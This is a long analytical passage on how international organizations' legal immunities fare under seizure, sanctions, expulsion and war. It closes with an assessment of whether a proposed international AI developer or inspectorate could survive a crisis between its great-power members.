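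Israel gave two justifications for taking the college. Netanyahu said UNRWA employees were involved in terrorism (i24NEWS, *UN condemns 'unlawful seizure' of UNRWA facility in East Jerusalem*, 2026). The Foreign Ministry argued that the Jewish National Fund, which buys and manages land for Jewish settlement, has owned the plot since 1937 (Rosenberg, *UN threatens to sue Israel over seizure of UNRWA facility in Jerusalem*, 2026). UNRWA says that Jordan, which controlled the area at the time, provided the site in 1952.

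The property argument does not remove the convention's protection, because a building's status as UN premises depends on its function, not on who owns the land. Israel's sovereignty argument is stronger. If East Jerusalem were Israeli territory, Israel could withdraw its consent to UNRWA's presence there, as Sebutinde accepts. The court rejected that premise because it regards East Jerusalem as occupied. Even a lawful host that asks an agency to leave must respect the agency's property, so sovereignty would more easily justify closing the offices than seizing their contents.

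The court left it mainly to the UN to decide whether premises remain UN premises, which weakens any Israeli argument that the headquarters lost that status once UNRWA had left. It would also be odd if a state could end inviolability by forcing an organization out. The argument is weaker still at Kalandia, where UNRWA staff were inside preparing for the school year when the forces arrived. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, called this the fifth unauthorized entry since May.

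### Detentions and seizures in Yemen

In Yemen, the UN has to deal with the Houthis, an armed movement that has governed the capital, Sanaa, and much of the north for more than a decade. The Houthis detained a large group of UN employees and other aid workers in June 2024 and more in January 2025. The UN then paused its work in Saada, the movement's home province, where a World Food Programme employee died in detention that February. After an Israeli strike killed the Houthi prime minister in August 2025, Houthi forces raided UN offices in Sanaa and detained more staff. The UN moved its senior official for the country to Aden, outside Houthi control. In October, Houthi forces entered the UN compound in Sanaa, and in December the UN counted 69 employees in detention.

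The convention is an agreement between states, so a movement like the Houthis cannot join it. Mageste Castelar Campos notes that inviolability generally binds the states under whose jurisdiction an organization works, whereas the law of war also binds armed groups. The court's 2025 opinion was broader, requiring "all parties to the hostilities" to respect UN premises. Judge Cleveland wrote that Hamas and other armed groups must also respect UN immunities. If she is right, the Houthis have similar duties, but no treaty gives the UN a way to take a dispute with them to court.

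Even against a government, the convention gives most UN employees only limited protection from arrest. Experts on mission are immune from arrest, but ordinary officials are immune only for what they say and do in their official capacity. The Houthis have accused UN employees of spying, which lets them claim that their official work was only a cover. Under the convention, the Secretary-General decides whether an act was official, and states must give his decision great weight, but he has no means of making the Houthis do so.

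Detaining staff can harm aid more than losing an office. An agency can rent another building or work from another city, but it cannot responsibly send local employees to deliver food where the authorities may arrest them for working for the UN.

### A drone attack on peacekeepers in Sudan

On 13 December 2025, drones struck a UN logistics base in Kadugli, in the Sudanese state of South Kordofan, and killed six Bangladeshi peacekeepers. They belonged to the UN force for Abyei, an area that both Sudan and South Sudan claim. The Sudanese army blamed the Rapid Support Forces, the paramilitary group it was fighting, but the group denied responsibility.

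The 1994 convention on the safety of UN personnel forbids attacks on peacekeepers and their equipment and premises. It covers operations to maintain or restore international peace, so it generally excludes agencies such as UNRWA. Israel has also not joined it. Peacekeepers therefore have more explicit legal protection than relief workers do. But a drone operator can attack from a distance and deny it, which makes the treaty hard to enforce.

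### What the remedies have produced

Boards of inquiry establish what happened and can support a later claim, but they cannot make a government pay compensation or punish anyone. The boards on the Gaza wars of 2008–09 and 2014 made findings against Israel, which strengthened the UN's legal position but did not prevent much heavier damage after 2023.

The UN's right to claim compensation dates from a 1949 advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice, requested after an armed Jewish group murdered the UN mediator Folke Bernadotte in Jerusalem. The court advised that the UN could claim reparation from a state responsible for harm to its agents. Israel paid the sum the UN requested in 1950. Such a claim still depends on the state's willingness to negotiate, because the UN cannot sue a state before the court.

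The headline of Rosenberg's report, that the UN was threatening to "sue" Israel over Kalandia, is misleading. Guterres had warned Netanyahu that a dispute might arise under section 30 of the 1946 convention, in which case the UN would ask the court for another advisory opinion. Israel could treat the 2025 opinion as advice, but this one would be decisive, as in disputes under the IAEA agreement. By the time the court answered, however, the buildings that Jerusalem's city government plans for the Kalandia site, including a boys' high school, might already be in use. The city is investing more than 40 million shekels in the first stage.

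Courts have convicted a few people for attacks on the UN. In 2009 the Special Court for Sierra Leone, which the UN and the Sierra Leonean government had set up, convicted three rebel leaders over attacks on UN peacekeepers. The war was over by then and the three men were in custody. In Sudan the war continues, and those who attacked the base at Kadugli are not in custody. The International Criminal Court also probably lacks jurisdiction over that attack, because Sudan has not joined the court and the Security Council has referred only the region of Darfur to its prosecutor.

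## Sanctions and the exclusion of member states

An organization can rarely take a hostile government to court, but its other members may be able to exclude it. Several organizations did this to Russia after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, using methods with different legal effects.

Expulsion ends a state's membership under a clause in the constituent treaty. Suspension of rights takes away a state's vote or its seat at meetings, but the state remains a member and normally still owes its dues. An organization can also refuse services, such as loans or banking, to a state that keeps its membership. If the state was never a member, the organization can end its cooperation agreement with that state. The choice depends largely on the treaty. The Danube Commission's treaty, for example, had no expulsion clause, so the members had to improvise when they excluded Russia.

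### Expulsion from the Council of Europe

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization in Strasbourg that is separate from the European Union, does have such a clause. Under Article 8 of its founding Statute, its Committee of Ministers may suspend the representation rights of a member that has "seriously violated" its duties to respect human rights and the rule of law and to cooperate sincerely, and may ask that member to withdraw. If the member refuses, the Committee may set a date on which its membership ends. The Council had never used the article before 2022.

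On 25 February 2022, the day after the invasion began, the Committee suspended Russia's rights of representation. According to The Moscow Times' *Council of Europe Suspends Russia Over Ukraine Invasion* (2022), the suspension applied to both the Committee and the Parliamentary Assembly, where national parliamentarians sit. *Russia in the Council of Europe* reports that 42 of the 47 members voted in favour.

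On 15 March 2022 Russia gave notice that it was leaving the Council of Europe. The Parliamentary Assembly voted the same day for Russia's exclusion, by 216 to 0 with three abstentions, according to Ukrinform's *PACE votes for excluding Russia from Council of Europe*. The Committee of Ministers ended Russia's membership on 16 March, in *Resolution CM/Res(2022)2 on the cessation of the membership of the Russian Federation* (2022), rather than accept the notice, which would have taken effect at the end of the year.

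The lawyer Konstantinos Magliveras criticizes this procedure in *The Question of Expelling Recalcitrant Member States* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2022). He points out that the Committee never asked Russia to withdraw, although he reads Article 8 as requiring it, and that the Statute does not say whether the Committee may expel a member that has already given notice. Russia also had no chance to answer the accusations and no court to appeal to. The missing request made little difference, since Russia had announced its departure anyway. The lack of a hearing is more serious, because the Committee could use the same procedure against a member whose conduct was harder to judge than an invasion.

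Russia kept some obligations and rights after its expulsion from the Council of Europe. The Council's *Resolution CM/Res(2022)3 on legal and financial consequences of the cessation of membership* (2022) made it liable for its arrears and for its share of the 2022 budget up to 16 March. Russia remained a party to the Council treaties it had joined that are open to non-members. It remained a party to the European Convention on Human Rights until 16 September 2022, and the European Court of Human Rights could still hear complaints about its conduct before that date. Russia may attend the meetings at which the Committee of Ministers checks whether it has carried out the court's judgments, but it cannot vote.

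The Council of Europe was able to manage the loss of Russia's money. Agence Europe's *Committee of Ministers of Foreign Affairs in Turin saves Council of Europe’s* (2022) puts Russia's contribution for 2022 at almost €34 million, or 7 per cent of the budget. The remaining 46 members agreed in May 2022 to pay more. They covered a gap of over €27 million in 2022 and over €35 million in 2023, according to Agence Europe's *Parliamentary Assembly of Council of Europe calls for substantial increase* (2023).

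Russia had used its contribution as leverage before. The Assembly imposed sanctions on the Russian delegation in 2014, and Russia stopped paying in 2017. According to Leblanc's *After Russia’s suspension, Council of Europe asks member states to increase their financial contribution*, Russia resumed payment in 2019 in anticipation of its representatives' return. The other members made this kind of pressure much less useful in 2022 by dividing Russia's contribution among themselves.

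### What expulsion cost the applicants

People with complaints against the Russian state had the most to lose. When Russia left the European Convention on Human Rights in September 2022, the European Court of Human Rights had 17,450 pending applications against it, and Russia had not fully carried out 2,129 earlier judgments and decisions (Council of Europe, *Russia ceases to be party to the European Convention on Human Rights*, 2022). In June, Russia's parliament had passed a law allowing Russia to stop enforcing judgments made after 15 March (Agence Europe, *Russia is no longer State Party to European Convention on Human Rights*, 2022). A report on 2025 put Russia's unpaid compensation at more than €3 billion (summarized in Law Society of Ireland, *Pending Russia cases 44% of ECtHR files*).

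In September 2026 the court announced that it would not examine 879 of the remaining complaints. They came from more than 1,500 people and organizations, according to the Russian human rights group Memorial in *We Are Outraged by the ECHR's Decision to Strike Out 879 Applications* (2026). Three involved the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and others concerned torture in Chechnya and the persecution of Jehovah's Witnesses. The court used its power to drop a case when examining it further is "no longer justified", citing its limited resources and Russia's refusal to comply. It did not find the complaints unfounded.

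Meduza's *Europe's human rights court drops 879 Russian complaints* (2026) reports the reactions of three lawyers with clients among the applicants. Maxim Olenichev argued that the court could have issued short rulings of at most fifteen paragraphs, as it had in other Russian cases. Even an unpaid award accrues interest, and applicants can use a ruling to support an asylum claim. Vadim Prokhorov expects that victims may one day get compensation from frozen Russian assets. The third, an anonymous lawyer working in Russia, was also disappointed but conceded that the rulings made almost no practical difference.

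The court could still decide these cases after the expulsion, because Russia's obligations for the earlier period continued. The expulsion does not explain all of the delay, since the oldest complaint dated from 2007. But it left the court working on cases against a state that no longer helped fund it or answered its letters. Olenichev thinks the main reason for the decision was that other members could ask why they were funding this work.

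### Refusal of services at the Bank for International Settlements

The BIS cut off Russia's access but left its membership in place. On 10 March 2022 it announced that it had suspended the Russian central bank from "all BIS services, meetings and other BIS activities", as quoted in Euronews' *BIS suspends Russia central bank from all services* (2022). The National Bank of Ukraine had asked for this, according to its *Bank for International Settlements Suspends russian central bank’s Access to BIS Services*.

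The BIS cited sanctions, not misconduct by the Russian central bank, as the basis for the suspension. Al Arabiya's *Bank for International Settlements suspends Bank of Russia* (2022) quotes a spokeswoman as saying that the BIS was following international sanctions "as applicable" and would not be "an avenue for sanctions to be circumvented". "As applicable" leaves open whether the bank thought the sanctions bound it or merely chose to respect them. Its immunities do not oblige it to keep serving every member.

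The BIS kept serving both sides during the Second World War, but in 2022 it excluded Russia's central bank and went on meeting with the others. It had little choice, because Switzerland, its host, was applying most of the European Union's sanctions. The issuers of dollars, euros and pounds could also have blocked much of the bank's business with Russia by using their right to object to operations in their currencies.

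The World Bank (2022) also refused services when it stopped all its programmes in Russia and Belarus on 2 March. This had little effect on new lending, because the Bank had approved no new loans or investments in Russia since 2014 and no new lending to Belarus since mid-2020.

### The end of cooperation at CERN

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, could not expel Russia because Russia was an observer, not a member. Russia had no vote and made no annual contribution to the budget, and its institutes worked at the laboratory under a 2019 cooperation agreement.

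On 8 March 2022 the Council of CERN's member states suspended Russia's observer status and ruled out new collaborations. The resolution, published by CERN (2022), required a two-thirds majority of all members, the same majority the Council needs to grant observer status under its rules. Later that month the Council stopped accepting new people from Russian institutes and endorsed suspending exchanges of money, materials and staff.

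Ending the agreement itself took much longer. It ran for five years and renewed automatically unless one side gave six months' written notice, according to CERN's *Decision-making in respect of renewal of the International Cooperation Agreement* (2022). In June 2022 the Council declared that it intended to let the agreement expire, but said it would keep monitoring the situation. The Council made the final decision on 15 December 2023. Cooperation with Belarus ended on 27 June 2024 and with Russia on 30 November 2024, as CERN (2023) had announced. A spokeswoman for Russia's foreign ministry called the decision "politically motivated and absolutely unacceptable", according to World Nuclear News' *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow* (2024). But Russia had little legal basis for complaint, because both sides had agreed to the exit terms that CERN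 used.

The Council doesn't publish its votes. *Concerning CERN* (2024), an article by the science outlet T-invariant published in Meduza, repeats a report that Hungary, Israel, Italy, Serbia, Slovakia and Switzerland abstained in December 2023. If that is right, at most 17 of the 23 members voted to end the agreement. A two-thirds majority is 16, so the decision may have been close.

Before the invasion, about 1,000 scientists from institutes in Russia worked with CERN, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine, CERN ceases* (2024). Bluewin's *Nuclear research Cern ends collaboration with institutes from Russia and Belarus* (2024) reports that fewer than 350 remained by November 2024, most of whom did not live in Geneva. CERN and its partners had to replace 2.3 million Swiss francs a year for the running costs of experiments, as well as 50 million francs'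 worth of equipment and other contributions to upgrades.

The Council aimed the measure at institutes rather than nationality, so Russians with jobs at institutes elsewhere could stay. About 90 scientists found such posts in Europe or the United States. Roughly 100 doctoral students who had to leave kept access to CERN's data for a year so they could finish their theses.

CERN also kept its agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, near Moscow. The institute is an international organization with 16 member countries, but Tetiana Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian physicist who works on a CERN experiment, told Physics Today that Russia provides nearly 80 per cent of its budget and 93 per cent of its employees. In June 2024, according to T-invariant's sources, 13 of CERN's members voted to end this agreement too, short of the two-thirds they needed. CERN's 2022 resolution on the institute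 had required only a simple majority of those voting, so 13 votes would have been enough under that rule.

The institute's separate legal existence thus preserved access to CERN that Russia's own laboratories had lost. That access was limited, since the restrictions of March 2022 stayed in force and nobody new could come. Russia then limited it further when Mikhail Kovalchuk, who heads the Kurchatov Institute, Russia's main nuclear research centre, forbade his staff to take positions at Dubna as a way back into CERN. He called the break with CERN a "gift" because it brought Russian specialists home.

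### Purpose against universality

Supporters of exclusion argue that an organization cannot keep a member whose conduct contradicts the organization's purpose. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe's *Consequences of the Russian Federation's aggression against Ukraine* (2022) accuses Russia of disregarding the organization's "very essence". At CERN the argument was partly about security. The laboratory's founding convention forbids it to concern itself with military work. Hryn'ova said the Dubna institute was collaborating with at least 78 Russian institutes under sanctions for trying to obtain items for the Russian military. Borys Grynyov, the Ukrainian representative on CERN's Council, warned that the institute gave Russian spies access to the laboratory, although CERN describes its work as peaceful and transparent.

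Opponents of exclusion answer that an organization loses its influence over a state by excluding it, and that the people who suffer are often not the ones responsible. The Council of Europe's own Secretary General warned that millions of Russians would lose the protection of the human rights convention (Council of Europe, *Secretary General*, 2022). Some physicists in a group called Science4Peace similarly argued that CERN had always fostered work across borders. Sasha Glazov, a physicist in Hamburg who comes from Dubna, told Physics Today that young Russians without access to CERN might turn to China or put their skills to military use.

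When an organization expels a state, it loses whatever influence it still had over that state. Prokhorov recalls that Russia changed some practices in the early 2000s after losing cases in Strasbourg, but says that later it only paid compensation. On his account, the court had lost most of its influence over Russian law before 2022, though its findings and the payments still mattered to individuals. An organization would lose more by expelling a state early, while the state still responds to criticism.

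The effect of excluding a member also depends on the organization's work. CERN can run its accelerator without Russian institutes, though with some loss, and the BIS can serve other central banks. A nuclear inspectorate would defeat its own purpose if it expelled the state it most needed to inspect. The League's expulsion of the Soviet Union in 1939 had a similar flaw, because it removed the invader from the one body that was supposed to settle the dispute. The Council of Europe limited the effects of excluding Russia by keeping its court's jurisdiction over earlier events, and CERN did so by continuing to work with individual Russians. Both arrangements make it easier for Russia to return later, though neither gave it much reason to want to.

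### American sanctions on the International Criminal Court

Excluding a member normally takes the agreement of many governments, but a government with a large enough financial system can put pressure on an organization by itself, as the United States did to the International Criminal Court from 2025.

In November 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, Yoav Gallant, over the war in Gaza. Neither Israel nor the United States has joined the court, and both deny that it has jurisdiction over their citizens. The court holds that it may try anyone for crimes committed on a member's territory, and it treats Palestine as a member. On 6 February 2025 President Trump signed an order allowing sanctions on people who took part in such cases. The order named the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan. By the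 end of that year the United States had sanctioned eleven of the court's elected officials, eight judges and three prosecutors.

The order froze any property these officials had in the United States, barred them from entering the country and forbade Americans to provide them with money, goods or services. Khan lost access to his Microsoft email account, although Microsoft denied ever having stopped serving the court itself. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge whom the United States listed in August 2025, said that American companies had closed his accounts for shopping, travel and payments, and that a booking site had cancelled his reservation at a hotel in France. Some banks outside the United States also turned listed officials away.

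The court prepared for sanctions on the whole institution. It paid its staff's salaries for the rest of 2025 in advance, in case it was cut off from its banks, and decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package. These precautions could reduce its dependence on American suppliers but could not restore the credit cards that judges had lost because of sanctions.

The sanctions slowed the court's work and made its officials' lives harder, but they did not close it. In March 2025, a month after Trump's order, it took custody of former Philippine president Rodrigo Duterte. Because the sanctions targeted individuals, the court could still pay rent, receive its members' contributions and hold hearings. Sanctions on the court itself would threaten all of these, because suppliers would take a risk with every payment and software licence.

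### How secondary sanctions get round immunity

American companies have to obey American sanctions. Secondary sanctions put pressure on foreigners too, by threatening to penalize those who deal with a listed person or body. The order of February 2025, for example, allowed the US government to list anyone who gave material support to a person it had already listed.

Suppose a Dutch bank holds a sanctioned judge's account. Dutch law lets it keep the account, but if the US government sanctioned the bank too, other banks would stop handling its dollar payments, which could ruin it. The account earns the bank very little, so closing it is the safe choice even if a penalty is unlikely. A software company or an insurer can make the same calculation, and many will go further than the sanctions require because they would rather lose one customer than pay lawyers to find the exact limit.

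None of this breaches the court's headquarters agreement with the Netherlands, which restrains the Dutch authorities. They have not searched the building, frozen an account or arrested anyone. The bank did not sign the agreement and may usually choose its customers. The United States did not sign it either, and has not joined the treaties that grant the court its immunities. It can enforce the sanctions by controlling access to its own market, without sending an official to The Hague.

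Sanctions can affect an organization even when they are not aimed at it. The New Development Bank in Shanghai was founded by Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, none of which had imposed sanctions over Ukraine. Yet on 3 March 2022 the bank put new transactions in Russia on hold, citing "unfolding uncertainties and restrictions" and its duty to follow sound banking principles (New Development Bank, 2022). Its members had not voted to punish Russia, but the bank raises money from international investors and could not ignore what those investors' governments had forbidden.

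The host state can offer some help. The European Union's blocking statute forbids European companies to comply with listed foreign sanctions, and Guillou urged the EU to use it for the court. A company would then face a European penalty for closing the account and an American one for keeping it, and a company with a large American business would probably still fear the American penalty more. A host could do more by having its central bank hold the organization's money, since a foreign government would hesitate to sanction a central bank for paying a few salaries, but the organization would then depend more on its host.

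## Whether an international AI body's immunities would hold

The International Criminal Court responded to American sanctions partly by replacing its office software. An international body that trained AI models would have much more trouble replacing its chips, because only a few companies can make them. Researchers have proposed some bodies that would develop advanced AI and others that would inspect its developers. They have written far more about what these bodies would do than about how the bodies would survive a conflict between their members.

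### Three proposals

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose a joint developer, MAGIC, that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban everyone else from using more than about 10²⁴ calculations to train a model (that is, to have it learn from data). The work would take place in a single guarded facility, cut off from the internet, with closely vetted staff. Hausenloy and colleagues want the site to be politically and geographically neutral, and suggest a country like Singapore, which has strong relations with both the United States and China.

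They do not discuss immunities, war or what happens when a member leaves, but one of their security rules raises a question about immunity. They want scientists who leak secrets to risk prison. An international organization has no prisons, so a state would have to prosecute the scientist, and the body might first have to waive the scientist's immunity.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes an International AI Agency that would set safety standards, check that developers followed them and help spread the technology's benefits. It could begin with remote checks and later send inspectors to data centres. Belfield borrows from the IAEA's inspection system but not from the IAEA's agreement on immunities. The paper also describes a joint developer run by the United States, its allies and private companies. Its members would be less likely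 to fight each other than MAGIC's members would be, but China would be outside the project and would owe it no immunities.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) is a more detailed draft treaty, meant to stop states and companies from building AI that is much smarter than people at every mental task. Members would move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into declared facilities, where inspectors could monitor it. The United States and China would initially be the only members of the governing council. They would pay the whole budget and decide by consensus, and each could veto the decisions of the technical staff.

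The draft's articles on governance, inspections, disputes and withdrawal do not provide for a headquarters or for immunities like those in the UN's 1946 convention, which forbids members to interfere with the organization's property. A state that withdraws must give twelve months' notice and remove or disable its large clusters during that time, but a government that is leaving because it fears a war might not comply. The articles do not cover a war between the two leading members. They do allow any member, as a last resort, to sabotage, seize or bomb AI hardware that another state is using to build superintelligence, and the other members promise not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression.

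Scher and colleagues also expect the United States and China to verify the treaty for themselves, using satellites and other intelligence. This makes the system less dependent on immunities, because satellites can keep working after a government expels the inspectors. But the technical staff would have to give both countries everything they learned, unfiltered, and would keep a register of the location, type and number of chips in every large cluster. The IAEA's inspection data became a problem once Iran feared that it could guide bombers. Under this treaty, each great power would have a list of the other's data centres from the start.

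### What is new about an AI body

After the Second World War, the Dutch and Belgian central banks could accept gold from the BIS to replace what Germany had taken. But a government that copied an AI model could return the original and keep using the copy. Restitution would therefore be nearly worthless to an AI body, so its immunities would have to prevent the theft.

The existing conventions also leave it unclear which immunity would cover a trained model. A model consists mostly of numbers called weights, which fit on ordinary storage devices. A lawyer could argue that the conventions protect the weights as the body's property or as its documents, but the drafters did not have AI models in mind. A new treaty could settle this by explicitly protecting the weights, including copies that a company stores for the body.

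A joint developer would also need far more from the outside world than the League or the BIS did. Belfield estimated in 2024 that the largest training run of 2030 could use tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of electricity, about as much as a city of a million people, after hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. Many steps in making the chips depended on only one to three companies, while each type of sensitive nuclear equipment had between six and 59 manufacturers.

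Governments already use this dependence as leverage. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* reports that the United Arab Emirates agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for access to Nvidia's chips and other American technology. A neutral country that wanted to host an AI body might face a similar demand. If it accepted, it would get the chips but would look much less neutral to China.

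### Data centres in the Iran war

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres. Drones directly hit two in the United Arab Emirates, and another exploded near the third, in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the Uptime Institute, which rates data centres, called this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size.

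AWS divides each region into several zones so that customers can keep working if one fails. The March strikes disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates. They disrupted about 60 services, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*, and affected banks, payments and delivery apps. In April the company lost a second zone in Bahrain, which took the whole region offline.

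Some customers lost data permanently. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026) reports that in September AWS gave up trying to recover data stored only in Bahrain or in one of the Emirati zones. After the first damage in Bahrain, AWS had advised customers to switch to other regions, and most saved their work by doing so before the April failure, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*.

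The Iranian news agency Fars claimed that Iran had targeted the Bahrain site for supporting enemy military and intelligence work. The US military does use AWS, as Kahn (2026) explains in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*. Several news organizations reported that the military had used Claude, an AI model that runs on AWS, to help identify targets in Iran. AWS declined to comment on the Iranian claim, and it is not publicly known whether the strikes interrupted any military work.

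Military use can make a data centre a lawful target, so an AI body that rented space in a commercial one could be at risk because of another customer's military work. It could reduce this risk by using its own building and refusing military work. But if its model had obvious military uses, an enemy might still argue that the model made the building a lawful target.

An attacker can disable a data centre without hitting the chips. Kahn quotes Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, as saying that knocking out some of the cooling units can take a data centre fully offline. Generators are also exposed, and the fences and guards that keep out intruders do not stop drones.

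The Emirates have reportedly begun to redesign their largest AI project in response. They had planned a campus of 26 square kilometres in Abu Dhabi that would use 5 gigawatts, as much as Belfield projected for a single training run in 2030. In April Iran's armed forces published a video threatening the first phase of the campus, which is near an air base that hosts American troops. Reuters' anonymous sources now expect a network of smaller sites across the country. The government is also considering interceptors, jamming equipment and blast-resistant concrete, according to NDTV Profit's *UAE Rethinks Blueprint For US-Backed AI Hub Amid Iran Attack Fears*. G42, the Emirati company in charge, said work was going as planned.

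### Would rivals sabotage the project?

Iran attacked data centres during a war that had already begun. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that AI alone could provoke such attacks. If one state came close to a decisive advantage, they wrote, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and then, if necessary, by bombing data centres. They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and thought the threat could discourage states from seeking such an advantage.

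Critics doubt the analogy. A government can detect a missile launch, but it may not be able to tell from outside how close an AI project is to a breakthrough, so it could attack too early or too late. An attack might also only delay the project. The strikes on AWS lend some support to both sides, since they showed that a fairly weak military power can disable large data centres, but also that the work can continue elsewhere if its owners have moved it in time.

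Scher and colleagues want to make such attacks easier. They propose gathering chips in a few declared places, partly so that other states could more easily watch and disable them, which should deter cheating. The Emirates, by contrast, are spreading out their data centres so that an enemy cannot disable them all. A treaty can't fully satisfy both aims, because chips that are easy for an enforcing government to disable are also easy for an aggressor to disable.

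Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 among their precedents. The strikes also show a drawback of sabotage, since the IAEA lost track of Iran's enriched uranium afterwards. Bombing a data centre could similarly leave inspectors unsure which chips had survived and who had copies of the model.

A joint developer might reduce the temptation to attack, because a government with a share in the project has less reason to fear being left behind. But this reassurance lasts only while each member expects to receive its share. A great power outside the project would fear it as much as it would fear a rival's national programme, and perhaps more if the members had agreed to ban all other programmes.

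### A crisis during a training run

Suppose two great powers, A and B, belong to a joint AI developer whose facility is in a neutral country, H. All three countries have accepted an immunity convention like the UN's. The developer is two months from finishing a model when A and B mobilize their forces over a disputed island. Fighting has not begun, so neither can claim that war has suspended a treaty.

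| What the body needs | Who controls it | What an immunity would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | The states whose citizens they are | Legal action over official work, but not a recall or resignation |
| Electricity | H, and the countries that sell it fuel | Interference by H, but not a shortage |
| Chips | A, where the designer is based | Seizure of installed chips, but not refusal of spare parts |
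| Payments | Members through their dues; A through its banks | The body's money, but not a bank's choice of customers |
| Premises | H on the ground; A and B with their missiles | Entry and interference, but not the power station down the road |
| Votes | A and B | Nothing |

A could start by asking its citizens to come home. It would not have to arrest or conscript anyone, because a researcher who hopes to work in A again will probably comply. A few departures could do a lot of damage. Hausenloy and colleagues want MAGIC's scientists to work in separate compartments so that nobody can steal the whole project, but few of them could then take over a colleague's job.

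H would find it harder to keep its promise to supply electricity if B cut its gas exports. A data centre using 5 gigawatts would take a large share of the power in a country as small as Singapore. H could agree in advance to give the body the same priority as hospitals, but in a severe shortage H would have to choose between powering the training run and supplying its own population. B would not have breached the body's immunities, because B's gas contracts were with H.

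The convention bars H from seizing the chips already in the building. But a large cluster needs spare parts and software updates, and A can refuse export licences for both. A would be on weaker legal ground if it used a hidden switch to disable chips that the body already owned, since that looks much more like interference with property. The body might have trouble proving who did it, however.

Financial pressure would take effect more slowly. A could withhold its dues, which would leave only one other member paying under a budget like the one Scher and colleagues propose. If A also threatened sanctions on companies that dealt with the body, the body's bank and power supplier might stop serving it, as some companies stopped serving sanctioned judges.

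H's police could keep agents of either country out of the premises, but H could do much less to stop a missile. The convention would presumably still bind A and B if war broke out, but a government that believed its enemy was about to obtain a decisive weapon would probably accept a legal dispute over an attack. It could also cut the body's power without touching the body's own property, by damaging a substation that belonged to H's electricity company.

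The effect of a veto depends on what the rules provide when members disagree. A can stop a training run by withholding consent if every stage needs everyone's approval, but if stopping the run also needs approval, B can keep it going after A has lost confidence in it. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, American and Chinese inspectors must each approve certain medium-sized training runs before they begin, but either country could apparently veto an order from the technical staff to pause one.

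A and B could therefore each halt the project without breaching an immunity. They would need to break in or attack mainly to get the weights or to keep them from the other. By this stage, each may prefer that the model did not exist, because A suspects that B's engineers have already copied it and B worries about what A has hidden in the chips.

An inspectorate would be less exposed in some ways, since it needs only offices and a modest amount of electricity. It would have difficulty getting access to A and B. The draft treaty gives a state 24 hours to open a suspected site, but only after the whole council has agreed to the inspection. The United States and China, as council members, could each block an inspection of their own sites, and would most likely do so during the crisis that made the other want one. Remote monitoring might continue for longer. In one method that Belfield describes,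 an auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips, and a late answer suggests that a chip may be busy with undeclared training. But a government could cut the connection and blame the outage on the crisis.

### Design options and their costs

A seat in a neutral country would keep the facility out of the reach of either great power's police and courts. It would probably have weaker air defences than a site in A or B, and the host would depend on other countries for chips and perhaps for fuel. The host might also ask the body to keep quiet to avoid offending a belligerent, as the Swiss did with the League of Nations.

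Headquarters in a great power would be better protected against outsiders and more reliably supplied with whatever that country produced. But the host could take the model in an emergency, and the other great power would have only a treaty to prevent it. That risk probably rules out a great-power host for a joint developer, but an inspectorate could accept it more easily if it did not keep all its records there.

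Spreading the body's facilities across several sites would make it harder to destroy everything at once. The sites should be in different countries, since AWS lost all of its Bahrain region despite having several zones there. However, KultureGeek's *Les Émirats vont disperser et fortifier leur mégaprojet de data centers IA* points out that scattered sites need more high-speed connections and are harder to use as a single supercomputer. Hausenloy and colleagues consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories but warn that it would make security and control more difficult. Each site would also need its own host and headquarters agreement, and each host would have an opportunity to copy the weights.

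Storing encrypted backups abroad would be much cheaper than training in several places. The model would survive a strike, but the body could not continue training until it found another large cluster.

**A reserve seat.** The League's economists and the ILO had to look for new homes during a war. An AI body could sign a second headquarters agreement in peacetime, with visas, tax rules and immunities that would take effect as soon as its director invoked them. This would cost an inspectorate little, since it would need only some offices, a secure copy of its records and occasional practice. A joint developer could not afford to leave a second 5-gigawatt data centre idle. If it rented out the spare capacity, it would have to be able to evict its tenants, possibly including an army, at short notice. Its reserve seat would be more likely to preserve the organization and its backups than the training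 run.

Members could pay a year or two of dues in advance, which would protect salaries and electricity bills if some members suddenly refused to contribute. A reserve would not help if a government refused to license chips for export to the body. The body would also need to spread the money among several countries' currencies and banks. Members would lose the ordinary option of withholding dues to control the management, and a director with a large reserve could misuse it. A rule requiring two signatures, like the one that stopped Avenol from moving the League's money, would reduce the danger of misuse.

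**Succession rules.** In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the council appoints the technical body's director for four years and can recall the director. Since the council needs consensus, either great power could block a successor and leave the post empty if the term ended during a crisis. The treaty could name a deputy who would take over automatically and serve until the members agreed on someone else. But a government that liked the deputy would then have a reason to block every other candidate. Choosing a deputy from a smaller member might help, though both great powers would have to trust the deputy with the model.

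Members could agree in advance to stop training if, for example, one of them recalls its staff or mobilizes against another. The body would then encrypt the weights and divide the key among A, B and H, so that none of them could use the model alone. If A and B could both confirm that this had happened, neither would have much reason to bomb the building, whereas immunities only make an attack unlawful.

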